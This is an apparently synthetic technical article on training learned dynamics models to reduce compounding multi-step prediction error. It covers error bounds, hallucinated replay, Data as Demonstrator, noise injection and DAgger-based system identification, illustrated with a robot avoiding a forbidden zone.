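# Multi-step training objectives for reducing compounding prediction error

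## Learned dynamics models and how their errors grow

A learned dynamics model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how a system will change when an agent acts on it. Engineers fit the model to recorded data and then use it as a simulator, so that a planner can test a sequence of actions before a robot carries them out. Most of these models learn to predict one time step ahead, but planning needs predictions many steps ahead. Engineers usually get these by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, which lets small errors compound. Multi-step training objectives train the model to predict accurately over many steps. Compounding error is still an open problem, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists it among the main obstacles for world models, the current name for large learned simulators.

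### States, rollouts and costs

Suppose a wheeled robot must cross a room while staying out of a circular zone on the floor. Its state s is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, here its position and velocity. An action a is a command to its motors, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The true dynamics f map the state and action at step k to the next state, s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)). The dynamics model f̂ is a learned approximation of f.

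Each training example records a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. The one-step loss is the model's average error, often a squared distance, in predicting the next state from the true current state and action. To predict further ahead, the user applies the model to the robot's present state and first planned action, then repeatedly feeds the output back in with the next planned action. The predicted trajectory is called a rollout. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the rollout; for a robot that acts 50 times a second, H = 50 is one second.

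The zone is represented by a cost, a signal for unsafe states or actions. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, such zones are called "hazards", and an agent incurs a cost when it enters one. The simplest cost is 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, also includes a hazard cost that grows as the agent moves deeper into the zone, and it lets users adjust the limit on total cost. An agent violates a constraint when it reaches an unsafe state or its total cost exceeds that limit.

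A planner that uses a model to avoid violations can only check the model's rollout. If the rollout is wrong by half a metre, a path that looks clear may run through the forbidden zone. Search makes this worse, because a planner that compares thousands of action sequences and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost will tend to pick sequences whose danger the model misses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model exploitation, in which an agent that plans more inside a flawed model may also exploit its errors more.

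### Two causes of compounding

Compounding error is prediction error that grows along a rollout because each prediction after the first starts from a state that is already wrong. Two mechanisms produce it, and they are easy to confuse because error rises with the number of steps in both cases.

One way errors grow is by amplification. Some systems push nearby states apart. A pole balanced on a cart, for example, falls left or right depending on a tiny difference in its angle. Even a perfect model of such a system will turn a small error in the starting state into a large one. A learned model can also be unstable where the real system is not. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to a slot car on a track using a standard one-step method. The fitted model's largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, so an error in the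 corresponding direction grew by about 1.2% a step, or roughly 38-fold over 300 steps. With track position scaled from 0 to 1, the root mean squared error was 0.0125 over 50 steps and 0.54 over 300. Retraining the model with its own predictions among the inputs reduced the eigenvalue to 0.9986 and the 300-step error to 0.029.

The other cause is unfamiliar input. The model may predict a state that the real system never produces, and the training data does not constrain what it predicts from there. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example from a simple shooting game with three targets, each carrying a small bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone. Because a single image does not show which way a bullseye is moving, no model in the class can match the true dynamics exactly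 (the class is misspecified). The model with the lowest possible one-step error gets the bullseyes wrong in the first predicted image. That image resembles nothing in the training set, so the next prediction is worse, and within a few steps the targets themselves dissolve. The model is useless for planning, although it predicts everything except the bullseyes perfectly from real images. Talvitie also shows that another model in the same class makes the same one-step errors on real images, and so has the same one-step loss, but still makes sensible predictions from corrupted images.

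Training can change how a model behaves on its own faulty outputs, but no training method can remove error amplification inherent in the real system.

### The error recursion

Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted state ŝ(k) and the true state s(k), with both trajectories under the same actions and e(0) = 0. Adding and subtracting the model's prediction from the true state gives

e(k+1) = ‖f̂(ŝ(k), a(k)) − f(s(k), a(k))‖
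≤ ‖f̂(ŝ(k), a(k)) − f̂(s(k), a(k))‖ + ‖f̂(s(k), a(k)) − f(s(k), a(k))‖.

The first term on the right compares the model's outputs for two inputs that lie e(k) apart. If one step of the model can stretch a distance by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant, this term is at most L·e(k). The second term is the one-step error at a true state; call its upper limit ε. Hence

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε, and so e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

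The sum equals (L^H − 1)/(L − 1), or simply H when L = 1. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with world models, proves the bound in this form. With ε = 0.01, which for the robot could be one centimetre expressed in metres, the bound takes these values:

| L | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The three cases differ little at ten steps, but at fifty steps the error ranges from ten centimetres to more than the length of most rooms. Halving the one-step error halves every entry, while reducing L from 1.1 to 1 cuts the fifty-step error by a factor of 23.

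Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to random dynamics, where the error is a distance between probability distributions. They also showed that L can be the constant of the model or of the true system, whichever is smaller, and that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems. Their version assumes that the one-step error is below ε at every state and action, which is a strong condition because the one-step loss is only an average over recorded data. The derivation above needs the error to be below ε only at true states, but it also needs L to hold for the model at predicted states. Either way, the bound depends on the model's behavior at states the data may not include. Unfamiliar inputs make ε or L much larger than estimates from recorded transitions.

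Real error usually levels off even when the bound keeps growing. If L is below 1, the bound also levels off, at ε/(1 − L), which is 0.10 in the example. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the same limit for systems of connected nodes. If L is above 1, the size of the space limits the real error. A robot confined to a room cannot be further from its predicted position than the room is wide, if the prediction stays in the room too. *Forecast error growth* (Bach, Crisan and Ghil, 2024) describes this pattern for chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially and then saturate.

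L is a poor guide to which model will fail. It is a worst case over all states and directions, and a real trajectory rarely encounters the worst case at every step. Song and Cai estimated this amplification factor for seven kinds of 50-node network. The fully connected network had a factor of about 225, yet its error after 32 steps was the lowest of the seven and none of its three runs diverged. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs hold most of the links, the factor was about 24 and all three runs diverged.

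The shape of the error curve also depends on the task and the architecture. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four architectures on simple simulated physics. One, which computes each state from only the previous state, had low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The other three had flatter curves. On a task with a spinning object, the error eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

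### Why bounds on value error look milder

Reinforcement learning theory contains a result that seems to contradict all this. The simulation lemma concerns the error in a policy's value, meaning the total reward or cost it collects, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it as

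value error ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × average of ‖P̂ − P‖₁.

Here V_max is the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, P̂ and P are the predicted and true next-state distributions, and the average is taken over the states the policy actually visits. Relative to V_max, the error grows only linearly with the horizon, without a factor of L^H.

The one-step error on the right-hand side, ‖P̂ − P‖₁, measures how much probability the model places on wrong next states, however near or far they are. If the model picks a wrong state with probability δ at each step, the chance that the rollout has left the true path by step H is at most Hδ, and the loss in value after that is at most V_max. The error isn't amplified further because the calculation already assigns the maximum loss to any departure.

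In practice, models rarely have a small ‖P̂ − P‖₁. Most are deterministic and minimise squared distance. A prediction that is one centimetre off puts all its probability on a wrong state, so ‖P̂ − P‖₁ takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound becomes vacuous. Jiang tentatively attributes the problem to the one-step error, which is not of the type the theory requires, rather than to the accumulation of errors. As support, Jiang cites Talvitie's impossible images, which a model with small ‖P̂ − P‖₁ would seldom produce.

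Squared distance is still a sound loss when the value computed in the model changes smoothly with the state, because nearby states then have similar values. Linear control problems with quadratic costs meet this condition. The robot's zone may not, because if the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the border, an error of one centimetre can reverse the predicted outcome. A guarantee about average reward therefore needs further argument before it applies to a safety constraint.

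### What drives the growth in practice

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the possible causes one at a time. Their main test system was linear, with three state variables and eigenvalues they could set. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories with the one-step loss and measured the rollout error on 100 others.

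The system's own dynamics had the largest effect on how the error grew. With eigenvalues well below 1, the error did not compound and soon reached a steady level. As the eigenvalues approached 1, accuracy deteriorated quickly, and above 1 the trajectories diverged too fast for the team to compute the error. More random noise raised the level of the error without making it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 also raised the baseline error but not its growth rate, as long as the researchers kept the strength of the interactions between variables fixed. When they let that strength rise with the dimension, the error compounded rapidly, which again suggests that its growth depends mainly on the dynamics.

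Choices about the model mattered less than some other factors. Network depth, layer size and training-set size made little difference on the linear system. On simulated robots, the type of model mattered, but the best type varied by robot.

The study has two limitations. First, the effect of the actions on the system changed at random from one trajectory to the next, and the network could not learn it. When the researchers removed that effect, the error fell by a factor of about 100, so much of the error in the main experiment was unavoidable for any model. Second, every neural network in the comparison was trained one step at a time, so the small influence of model design is not evidence that a different training objective would achieve little. The study does establish that a result from a stable system predicts little about an unstable one. In most cases the error levelled off only after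 the predictions had become useless for control, so a flat error curve does not show that a model's predictions are usable.

### Measuring long-horizon error

The basic measurement is a curve of error against horizon. The evaluator takes recorded trajectories that the model has not seen, starts a rollout at a recorded state, supplies the recorded actions, and compares the predicted and true states at each step. Since positions and velocities have different units, the error needs some normalisation. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, prefer R2, the share of the variance in the true states that the predictions explain:

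R2(h) = 1 − (mean squared error at horizon h) / (variance of the true states).

A perfect model has an R2 of 1, a constant prediction of the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse than that constant scores below 0. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) reports the average of R2(h) over horizons 1 to 50, which is convenient for ranking models but does not show the horizon at which a model stops being useful. The comparison also depends on the test data. In *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), several models of a cart and pole performed almost identically on data from a random policy but clearly differently on data from a half-trained policy.

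Another common measure is normalised root mean squared error, which divides the error by the typical spread of the states. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) used it to test a recurrent dynamics model of a four-legged robot over 368 steps, about seven seconds. A copy trained by teacher forcing, where the input at every step is the recorded true state, scored 3.8. A copy trained on rollouts, where the model's own predictions are the inputs after the first step, scored 0.54. Always predicting the training mean scored 0.94, and holding the last observed state scored 1.1. The sevenfold gap between the two copies is therefore misleading, because the teacher-forced copy did worse than both of these simple baselines.

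Comparing models with a prediction of the mean can also show that an improvement is not useful. Singh's rollout-trained transformer scored 2.0, compared with 13 for a teacher-forced version that had diverged, but both did worse than predicting the mean. These scores come from only four trajectories and the transformers were untuned, so they are weak evidence about transformers in general. They do show why a ratio between two models should be reported with a trivial baseline.

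A flat error curve also needs to be compared with the baseline, because a rollout's error can level off and still be higher than that of a constant prediction. Bach and colleagues show that a forecast which looks realistic but has lost all connection with the true trajectory has an expected squared error of twice the natural variance, while the error of always predicting the mean equals the variance. A low error also doesn't guarantee a useful model. On Lambert and colleagues' linear system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network, but it would be useless for control. Similarly, a constant prediction of the robot's average position can't be used to predict when the robot will enter the zone.

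Researchers have responded to compounding error in four ways. They can include the model's own predicted states in its training inputs. They can use a loss that sums the error over several steps of the model's own rollout. They can train a model to output the state H steps ahead in one evaluation. Or they can generate the whole trajectory, for example with a diffusion model that starts from noise and refines all the steps together.

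## Adding the model's own predictions to its training inputs

Recorded data contain no examples of what a model should predict after it has made a mistake, but engineers can build such examples from the recordings. Suppose the wheeled robot is 2.00 metres along its path at step 10 of a recording and 2.02 metres along at step 11, but the model's rollout predicts 2.05 metres for step 10. The ordinary training pair has 2.00 as its input and 2.02 as its target. The added pair changes the input to 2.05 and keeps the recorded action and the target. Such pairs train the model to return towards the true trajectory after an error.

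### Hallucinated replay

In *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), Talvitie called this technique hallucinated replay, after experience replay, which retrains on randomly chosen past data. The algorithm picks a recorded trajectory and a time step at random and uses the true observation at that step as the target. In the model's input, it replaces one or more earlier observations with samples from the model but keeps the recorded actions. It then adds the new input-target pair to the training set.

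Talvitie's models predicted each observation from the previous two, so either or both inputs can be replaced with predictions. The "shallow sample" variant replaces only the most recent observation, using a one-step prediction from real data. Because a wrong observation stays in the input for two steps, "deep sample" replaces one of the two at random. "Deep context" runs the model from some steps back and uses several consecutive observations from that rollout. It draws the rollout's length l with probability 1/2^l, which keeps most rollouts short. All three variants assume a deterministic environment, because in a random environment even a perfect model can sample an outcome that differs from the recorded one.

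The test problem was a small game called Mini-Golf. Each observation is a 20 × 3 pixel black-and-white image showing a ball, a wall and a pit with a cover that slides back and forth. The agent can hit the ball once. The ball knocks down the wall, bounces back to the left edge and returns to the right. If the cover is over the pit when the ball reaches it, the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the ball falls in. The agent therefore has to predict many steps ahead to know when to hit.

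A separate model predicted each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it in the last two images, along with the last two actions. A neighbourhood of 9 × 3 pixels contains enough information for perfect prediction, but Talvitie first used 7 × 3. At that size, the inputs for a pixel beside the ball do not show whether the ball is about to bounce off the wall, so the model sometimes predicts a stray black pixel there. As in the shooting game, one impossible image leads to worse ones, and the picture soon becomes unrecognisable.

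At every step the planner ran 50 rollouts of up to 80 steps for each available action, with random actions after the first, and chose the action with the highest average reward. Over 30 trials, it played no better than random when its model was trained on real data alone, with or without ordinary replay, and almost perfectly with each of the three forms of hallucinated replay. The models trained with hallucinated replay had no better one-step likelihood on real data than the others, and in one case much worse. They still produced the stray pixel, but they had learned that a lone black pixel turns white at the next step.

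Deep sample gave better plans than deep context, even though the model's whole input soon consists of its own predictions during planning. Talvitie suggests that samples from long rollouts were too noisy early in training, or that the result is specific to the game. More recent evidence from a four-legged robot favours longer rollouts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured how fast a small error grows inside models trained on their own predictions. The growth rate was +0.61 per second for one-step training and +0.44 for two steps. It was −0.43 for eight steps and −1.38 for 32, which means that small errors died out. A previously released model was an exception, because its errors were low despite a growth rate of +0.70.

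### Where hallucinated replay helps

With the sufficient 9 × 3 neighbourhood, Talvitie found that models learned more slowly with hallucinated replay than with ordinary replay, though they eventually caught up. The model's samples are close to meaningless at the start of training, and using ordinary replay for the first 50 episodes removed most of the gap. Adding five more walls, which forced the planner to use much longer rollouts, did not give hallucinated replay an advantage. The errors of these half-trained models were specks scattered across the image, which are harder to learn to correct than the recognisable mistake that the 7 × 3 models kept repeating.

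With neural networks, the delayed start instead made planning worse, because the sudden change in the inputs disrupted what the hidden units had learned. No training method produced a useful model with two hidden units, and ordinary replay was good enough with ten. With five, ordinary replay learned quickly but levelled off at mediocre play, and hallucinated replay eventually overtook it. Hallucinated replay is most useful when a model can represent some of the dynamics but not all of them.

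In another version of the game, the screen displayed the score at the end of each episode. The pixel models could not predict this display, but in real data it matched the reward perfectly, so the reward model learned to rely on it. During rollouts the predicted display was wrong, so the predicted rewards became erratic and planning failed. Hallucinated replay did not make the display easier to predict, but it trained the reward model to use the ball's position instead. A model that predicts safety costs could fail in the same way if it relies on a sensor reading that is accurate in the recordings but wrong in the rollout.

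### Data as Demonstrator

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, turned the same kind of training pair into a repeated procedure, Data as Demonstrator (DaD):

1. Train a first model on the recorded one-step pairs.
2. Roll the model out from the start of each recorded trajectory to its end.
3. Pair each predicted state ŝ(k) with the recorded next state s(k+1).
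4. Add these pairs to the data set, keep all earlier pairs, and train a new model on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the model with the lowest rollout error on separate validation trajectories.

The last step is necessary because the rollout error does not always fall from one round to the next. Rollouts can also start at later points in a recording, which makes better use of the data. On long trajectories, the final predictions may be so far from the recording that training on the resulting pairs makes the model worse, and *Training Strategies for Time Series* (Venkatraman, 2017) recommends discarding those pairs.

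The name comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. In an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the expert gives the correct action for the states that the learner reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. DaD uses the recording in place of the expert. The alternative, putting the real system into each predicted state and observing what happens next, may be dangerous, as with a helicopter flying upside down, or impossible. For instance, a model of a pendulum on a string of length 1 may predict a position that the real pendulum can never reach because it is not on the circle of radius 1.

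DaD treats the predicted states as fixed inputs, each paired with a target, and the learner does not calculate how a change to the model would have altered the earlier predictions (a stop-gradient). DaD therefore works with any supervised learner, including non-differentiable ones such as decision trees, whereas methods that pass gradients through the rollout need a differentiable model. However, the pairs go out of date when the model changes, because its rollouts then visit different states. Each round has to generate new pairs, which enlarge the data set by roughly its original size.

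### What the guarantee covers

On a model's own rollout, its output for the input ŝ(k) is the next predicted state, ŝ(k+1). The model's average loss on pairs from its own rollouts is therefore its rollout error. The guarantee for DaD bounds this quantity. Let f₁, …, f_N be the models from N rounds, and let

ε_N = the minimum over f of (1/N) × Σᵢ (average loss of f on pairs from the rollouts of fᵢ).

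ε_N is the loss of the best single model in the class, chosen with hindsight, on the pairs from all the rounds together. Venkatraman shows that at least one of the N models has a loss on its own rollouts of at most ε_N plus a term that goes to zero as N grows. For linear and kernel models with a regularised squared loss, the total error over H steps is at most proportional to H·ε_N once the number of rounds is roughly proportional to H, whereas the earlier bound grew like L^H.

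The proof requires a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model. Refitting a linear model to all the accumulated data meets this condition. The same argument does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights. The proof also assumes fresh trajectories in every round, but in practice DaD reuses a single batch.

A larger difficulty is that ε_N can be high even when the one-step loss is low. In the robot example, the added pair has an input of 2.05 metres and a target of 2.02. A robot actually at 2.05 metres and moving at the same speed would move to 2.07, and other recordings may contain that pair. A model cannot fit both pairs. If it minimises squared error on equal numbers of each, it will predict 2.045, which matches neither target. Stray pixels in Mini-Golf cause no such conflict because they never occur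 in real images. Venkatraman acknowledges that contradictory pairs can prevent DaD from finding a good model.

### Measured gains

Venkatraman compared DaD with one-step training on three simulated physical systems and five video scenes. The tests used kernel regression and, in some cases, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the rollout error on held-out trajectories before and after DaD, as a percentage of the size of the true signal, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100.

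| System | Kernel regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.0 → 3.3 | – |
| Cart and pole | 19.7 → 8.5 | 18.2 → 11.9 |
| Helicopter | 44.2 → 25.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 |
| Flag video | 80.7 → 67.2 | 86.3 → 29.4 |
| Beach video | 48.0 → 38.4 | 88.8 → 21.5 |
| Fireplace video | 92.8 → 81.4 | 97.3 → 91.2 |
| Pumpjack video | 18.6 → 15.4 | – |
| Wind farm video | 39.8 → 38.8 | – |

DaD reduced the error in every case, but the reduction ranged from 0.3% to 76%. The rollouts were short, with 30 steps for the pendulum and the cart and pole and at most 26 for the videos. The fireplace predictions remained only slightly better than zero. On the helicopter, the random forest was the better learner until DaD was applied, so comparing one-step models would have led to the wrong choice. The forests' large gains on the flag and the beach are the best evidence in the table for a method that does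 not need gradients.

The slot-car experiments of Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that DaD helps most when one-step training has produced an unstable model, as in the run described earlier. On a second recording, the one-step model was already accurate over 300 steps, and DaD reduced the error only from 0.0087 to 0.0079. At some horizons the one-step model was more accurate.

### Controlled systems and robots

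*Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended DaD to systems with actions. The input combines the predicted state with the action recorded at that step, and the target is still the recorded next state. The method uses the recorded action rather than the one the controller would have chosen in the predicted state, because the recorded next state resulted from the recorded action.

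They placed DaD inside a larger loop that fits a model, computes a controller from it, runs the controller on the system and adds the new data to the training set. They compared this with the same loop using one-step training. According to Venkatraman, the score penalised squared distance from the goal and squared control effort, so it does not measure safety violations. DaD greatly lowered this penalty for a simulated helicopter that had to hover after starting up to ten metres away. When the exploratory data came from random actions, the loop without DaD often failed to find a stable controller, while the loop with DaD succeeded. But when the loop collected no exploratory data, DaD made no significant difference.

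The gains were smaller where the actuators were noisy. Adding noise to the controls of a simulated cart and pole reduced DaD's advantage, and the improvement was limited in five trials on a Baxter robot arm, whose seven joints are all imprecise. In three trials on a wheeled robot that followed a precomputed sequence of commands without feedback, DaD produced a model that predicted better. A fixed sequence depends entirely on the model's rollout, whereas a controller with feedback can correct for some of the model's errors.

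Developers of video generators now use similar procedures, because their models also produce each frame from earlier output and drift. *Sensor2Sensor* (2026), which generates driving video, trains a first model on true previous frames, uses it to generate rollouts for the whole training set, and then trains a second model with some of the true history replaced by generated frames. *Clean Forcing* (2026) adds a corrector to a video model, regenerates the training data with the corrector running, and adds the result to the old data. *BAgger* (2025) plays generated videos backwards to make its training examples, so it needs no recorded target. A generated video starts sharp and degrades, so the reversed video shows a degraded scene becoming sharp. Reversal would not suit a dynamics model for control, because a falling pole would appear to rise.

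### Random noise as a cheaper substitute

Adding random noise to the recorded input, while keeping the true next state as the target, takes less time than generating rollouts during training. The noise stands in for the model's own error. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* to simulate water, sand and a sticky material they called "goop" as thousands of particles. Their rollouts stayed plausible over thousands of steps, although they trained the model only on single steps.

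In "Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks", the model predicts each particle's acceleration from its last five velocities. During training, the paper adds noise that builds up over the five velocities as a random walk, to resemble error accumulating in a rollout. This gave better rollouts than three other noise patterns with the same final variance. The paper also changes the target acceleration so that the next velocity matches the true one despite the noise. Without that adjustment, the model would learn to carry the error forward. Any model that predicts a change in state needs the same adjustment, whether the input error comes from noise or from a rollout.

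A one-dimensional example shows why noise stabilises a model. Suppose the state follows s(k+1) = a·s(k), the recorded states average zero with variance v, and training adds independent noise of variance σ² to each input. The linear model with the lowest squared error then multiplies its input by

b = a·v/(v + σ²).

In directions where the recordings do not vary, v and b are both zero, so the model removes errors. Where the recordings do vary, noise makes the multiplier b too small. With a = 1.0122, b falls below 1 once the noise exceeds about 11% of the standard deviation of the states. If the real system's multiplier is 1.0122, the model is then stable even though the system is unstable. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which stronger noise stabilises the model sooner but adds more bias.

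The amount of noise therefore needs tuning. Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates*, varied it for a model of a bending beam and measured the root mean squared error:

| Noise amplitude | One-step error | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00028 | 0.190 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00033 | 0.286 |
| 0.002 | 0.00043 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.00070 | 0.199 |

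The best noise setting cut the rollout error by almost 80% while raising the one-step error by about half. Ten times more or ten times less noise gave no benefit. Some developers set the noise scale from measured errors instead of searching for it. *Graph Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Blood Flow Simulation and Risk Assessment* (2025) bases the noise for its blood flow model on the errors of a model trained without noise. Varying the noise over time to follow those errors gave no clear improvement.

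Random noise can match the size of a model's errors without matching their pattern. A model's errors usually have a consistent direction. If the robot's model underestimates friction, its predicted position will move further ahead of the true one at every step, whereas random noise puts the robot ahead and behind equally often. *TRACE* (2026), a simulator for grains in contact, treats noise as only a partial remedy because it is small and independent, while the model's real errors are correlated between neighbouring grains and from one moment to the next. *Stable by Construction* (2026) notes that noise encourages stability only in the regions and directions that the perturbations reach. In Mini-Golf, random specks would rarely reproduce the one stray pixel beside the ball that ruins the rollout.

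Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless preferred noise to short rollouts of the model's own predictions. Rollouts take more computation, and in their experience training on short ones did not generalize as well to long sequences. Their comparison does not show whether noise is preferable to longer rollouts or to DaD, which rolls the model out along the whole trajectory.

The "pushforward trick", from *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022), keeps much of the simplicity of adding noise but uses the model's real errors. It runs the model forward briefly, treats the result as fixed data and trains the model on the next step. *BubbleML* (2023), a benchmark for simulating boiling liquids, reports that these errors resemble rollout errors more closely than Gaussian noise does. Using the trick in every training iteration failed, so *BubbleML* applied it with a probability that rose from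 zero during training and used Gaussian noise in the remaining iterations.

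## Correcting the model with fresh environment data, and what can be proved

Data as Demonstrator works from a fixed set of recordings, so it can correct the model only near the states in those recordings. A planner that uses the model may send the robot to other states. Engineers who can keep running the real system can also collect new data wherever the current plan leads, or run the model in parallel with the system and train it on the differences between the two. Both methods have proven performance guarantees, but the second guarantee requires conditions that many robots do not meet.

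### DAgger for dynamics models

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, began with the usual procedure, which they called Batch. It samples transitions from an exploration distribution ν, such as an expert's flights, fits a model to them and computes the best policy for that model. Let ε be the model's average error ‖P̂ − P‖₁ on this data. Let c(π) be the largest ratio between how often a policy π visits a state-action pair and how often ν samples it. For every comparison policy π′, the total cost J of the learned policy π̂ satisfies

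J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planning error + ½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) · C · ε,

where C grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

The factor c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can match a policy whose states are missing from the data. The weakness of Batch is that its bound also depends on c(π̂). If 0.1% of the exploration data comes from a corridor where the learned policy spends 10% of its time, c(π̂) is at least 100. Such cases are likely because planners tend to exploit a model's errors.

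Ross and Bagnell adapted DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm, to remove this factor:

1. Fit an initial model and compute a policy for it.
2. Collect a batch of transitions, half from ν and half by running the current policy on the real system.
3. Add the batch to all earlier data and refit the model.
4. Compute a new policy and return to step 2.

Half of each batch comes from the current policy, so no state-action pair can be more than twice as common under that policy as in the batch. The bound becomes

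J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planning error + c(π′) · C · (ε_class + regret).

Here π̂ is the best policy from all the rounds, and ε_class is the error of the best single model on the combined data from those rounds. The regret goes to zero for a no-regret learner. DAgger therefore either finds a good policy, if planning is accurate and ν is suitable, or shows that no model in the class fits the data.

Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter had to hover, with or without a one-step control delay that the linear model could not represent, and to circle a point with its nose facing inwards. They repeated each experiment 20 times with three choices of ν. In both hovering tests, DAgger learned a good policy with every choice of ν, while Batch learned one with only a single choice. DAgger eventually hovered better than the expert controller,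 which used a model linearised around the hovering state. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round stopped improving early. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further exploration data, which is why DAgger keeps the two halves equal.

DAgger has to solve a planning problem in every round. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) offers two algorithms that need less computation and have tighter performance bounds. Safety is a harder problem, because DAgger runs early, poor policies on the real system. In the hovering experiments, Ross and Bagnell stopped any training flight that strayed too far, because someone would have to recover a real helicopter at that point.

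Fresh data also help large video models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated control tasks. To collect more data, they generated candidate 32-step rollouts, scored each by signs of model error such as disagreement between repeated samples, and executed the highest-scoring one. The model adapted to unseen environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. Unlike DAgger, this method deliberately steers towards states where the model is likely to be wrong, which would be risky near a forbidden zone.

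### Running the model and the environment in parallel

DAgger still trains on true input states. In the shooting game with moving bullseyes, the model with the lowest one-step error is useless for planning, and new data of the same kind do not make it useful. DAgger also assumes a near-optimal planner, and *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that it can perform poorly with a weaker one. That paper introduced DAgger-MC, a variant for a simple planner. From the current state, the planner runs many rollouts for each possible first action, chooses later actions by a fixed rule ρ (usually at random), and picks the first action with the highest average reward.

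Talvitie's Hallucinated DAgger-MC combines this scheme with hallucinated replay. It uses a separate model for each step of the rollout, so a rollout of H steps needs models P̂₁ to P̂(H−1), with the reward counted in the starting state too. Each training rollout proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting state x and a first action b. With probability 1/2, take both from a run of the current plan. With probability 1/4, take both from ν. Otherwise, take x from the initial states or from one step after a sample of ν, and let the current plan choose b.
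2. Set the real state s and the model state z to x, and set the action a to b.
3. Apply a to the real system in state s and observe the next state s′.
4. Store the triple (z, a, s′) in the data set for step t.
5. Give z and a to the model for step t and sample its prediction z′.
6. Replace s with s′ and z with z′, draw the next action from ρ, and return to line 3 until the rollout ends.

After several rollouts, the algorithm refits each model to all the data stored for its step and computes a new plan. The mixture in line 1 covers the states that the current plan visits and, if ν is well chosen, the states that a good policy would visit. The algorithm tries the current plan's action in some of this second group of states, because the planner must also evaluate its own choices there.

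The main change from DAgger-MC, which stores (s, a, s′), is in line 4. The pair is ordinary at the first step, because z and s are equal, and hallucinated from the second step on. The algorithm requires placing the real system in states drawn from ν, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical machine.

### The chain of bounds

The planner needs accurate values for the rule ρ, because it uses them to rank the first actions. The value error is the average gap between the real and the modelled value of ρ over H steps. Let M be the largest reward in one step, and let D(t) and D̂(t) be the real and modelled distributions of states and actions at step t. Theorem 8 of Talvitie's paper is

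value error
≤ M · Σ γ^(t−1) · E‖D(t) − D̂(t)‖₁  (multi-step error)
≤ 2M · Σ γ^t · E[1 − P̂(s′ | z, a)]  (hallucinated one-step error)
≤ 2M/(1 − γ) · Σ (γ^t − γ^H) · E[1 − P̂(s′ | s, a)]  (ordinary one-step error).

The first sum runs from t = 1 to H and the others from 1 to H − 1. P̂(s′ | z, a) is the probability the model assigns to the true next state when its input is its predicted state z. In the last line, the model's input is the true state s.

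The first inequality holds because an error in the state distribution changes the expected reward at each step by at most M times the distance between the two distributions. The second holds because multi-step and hallucinated error are equal for any single sequence of actions, and averaging over several sequences can only make the hallucinated error the larger of the two. They are equal for a single sequence because the real system then reaches exactly one state at each step, and the distance between that outcome and the model's distribution is twice the probability the model assigns to other states.

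The third inequality compares two ways of counting errors. The ordinary bound counts every state in a rollout as wrong from the first wrong one onwards, whereas the hallucinated error falls again if the model returns to the true trajectory. Suppose a model misses the true next state 1% of the time, whether its input is right or wrong. With γ = 0.9 and H = 15, the hallucinated bound is 0.14M and the ordinary bound is 0.81M. The hallucinated bound does not have this advantage if the model never returns to the true trajectory.

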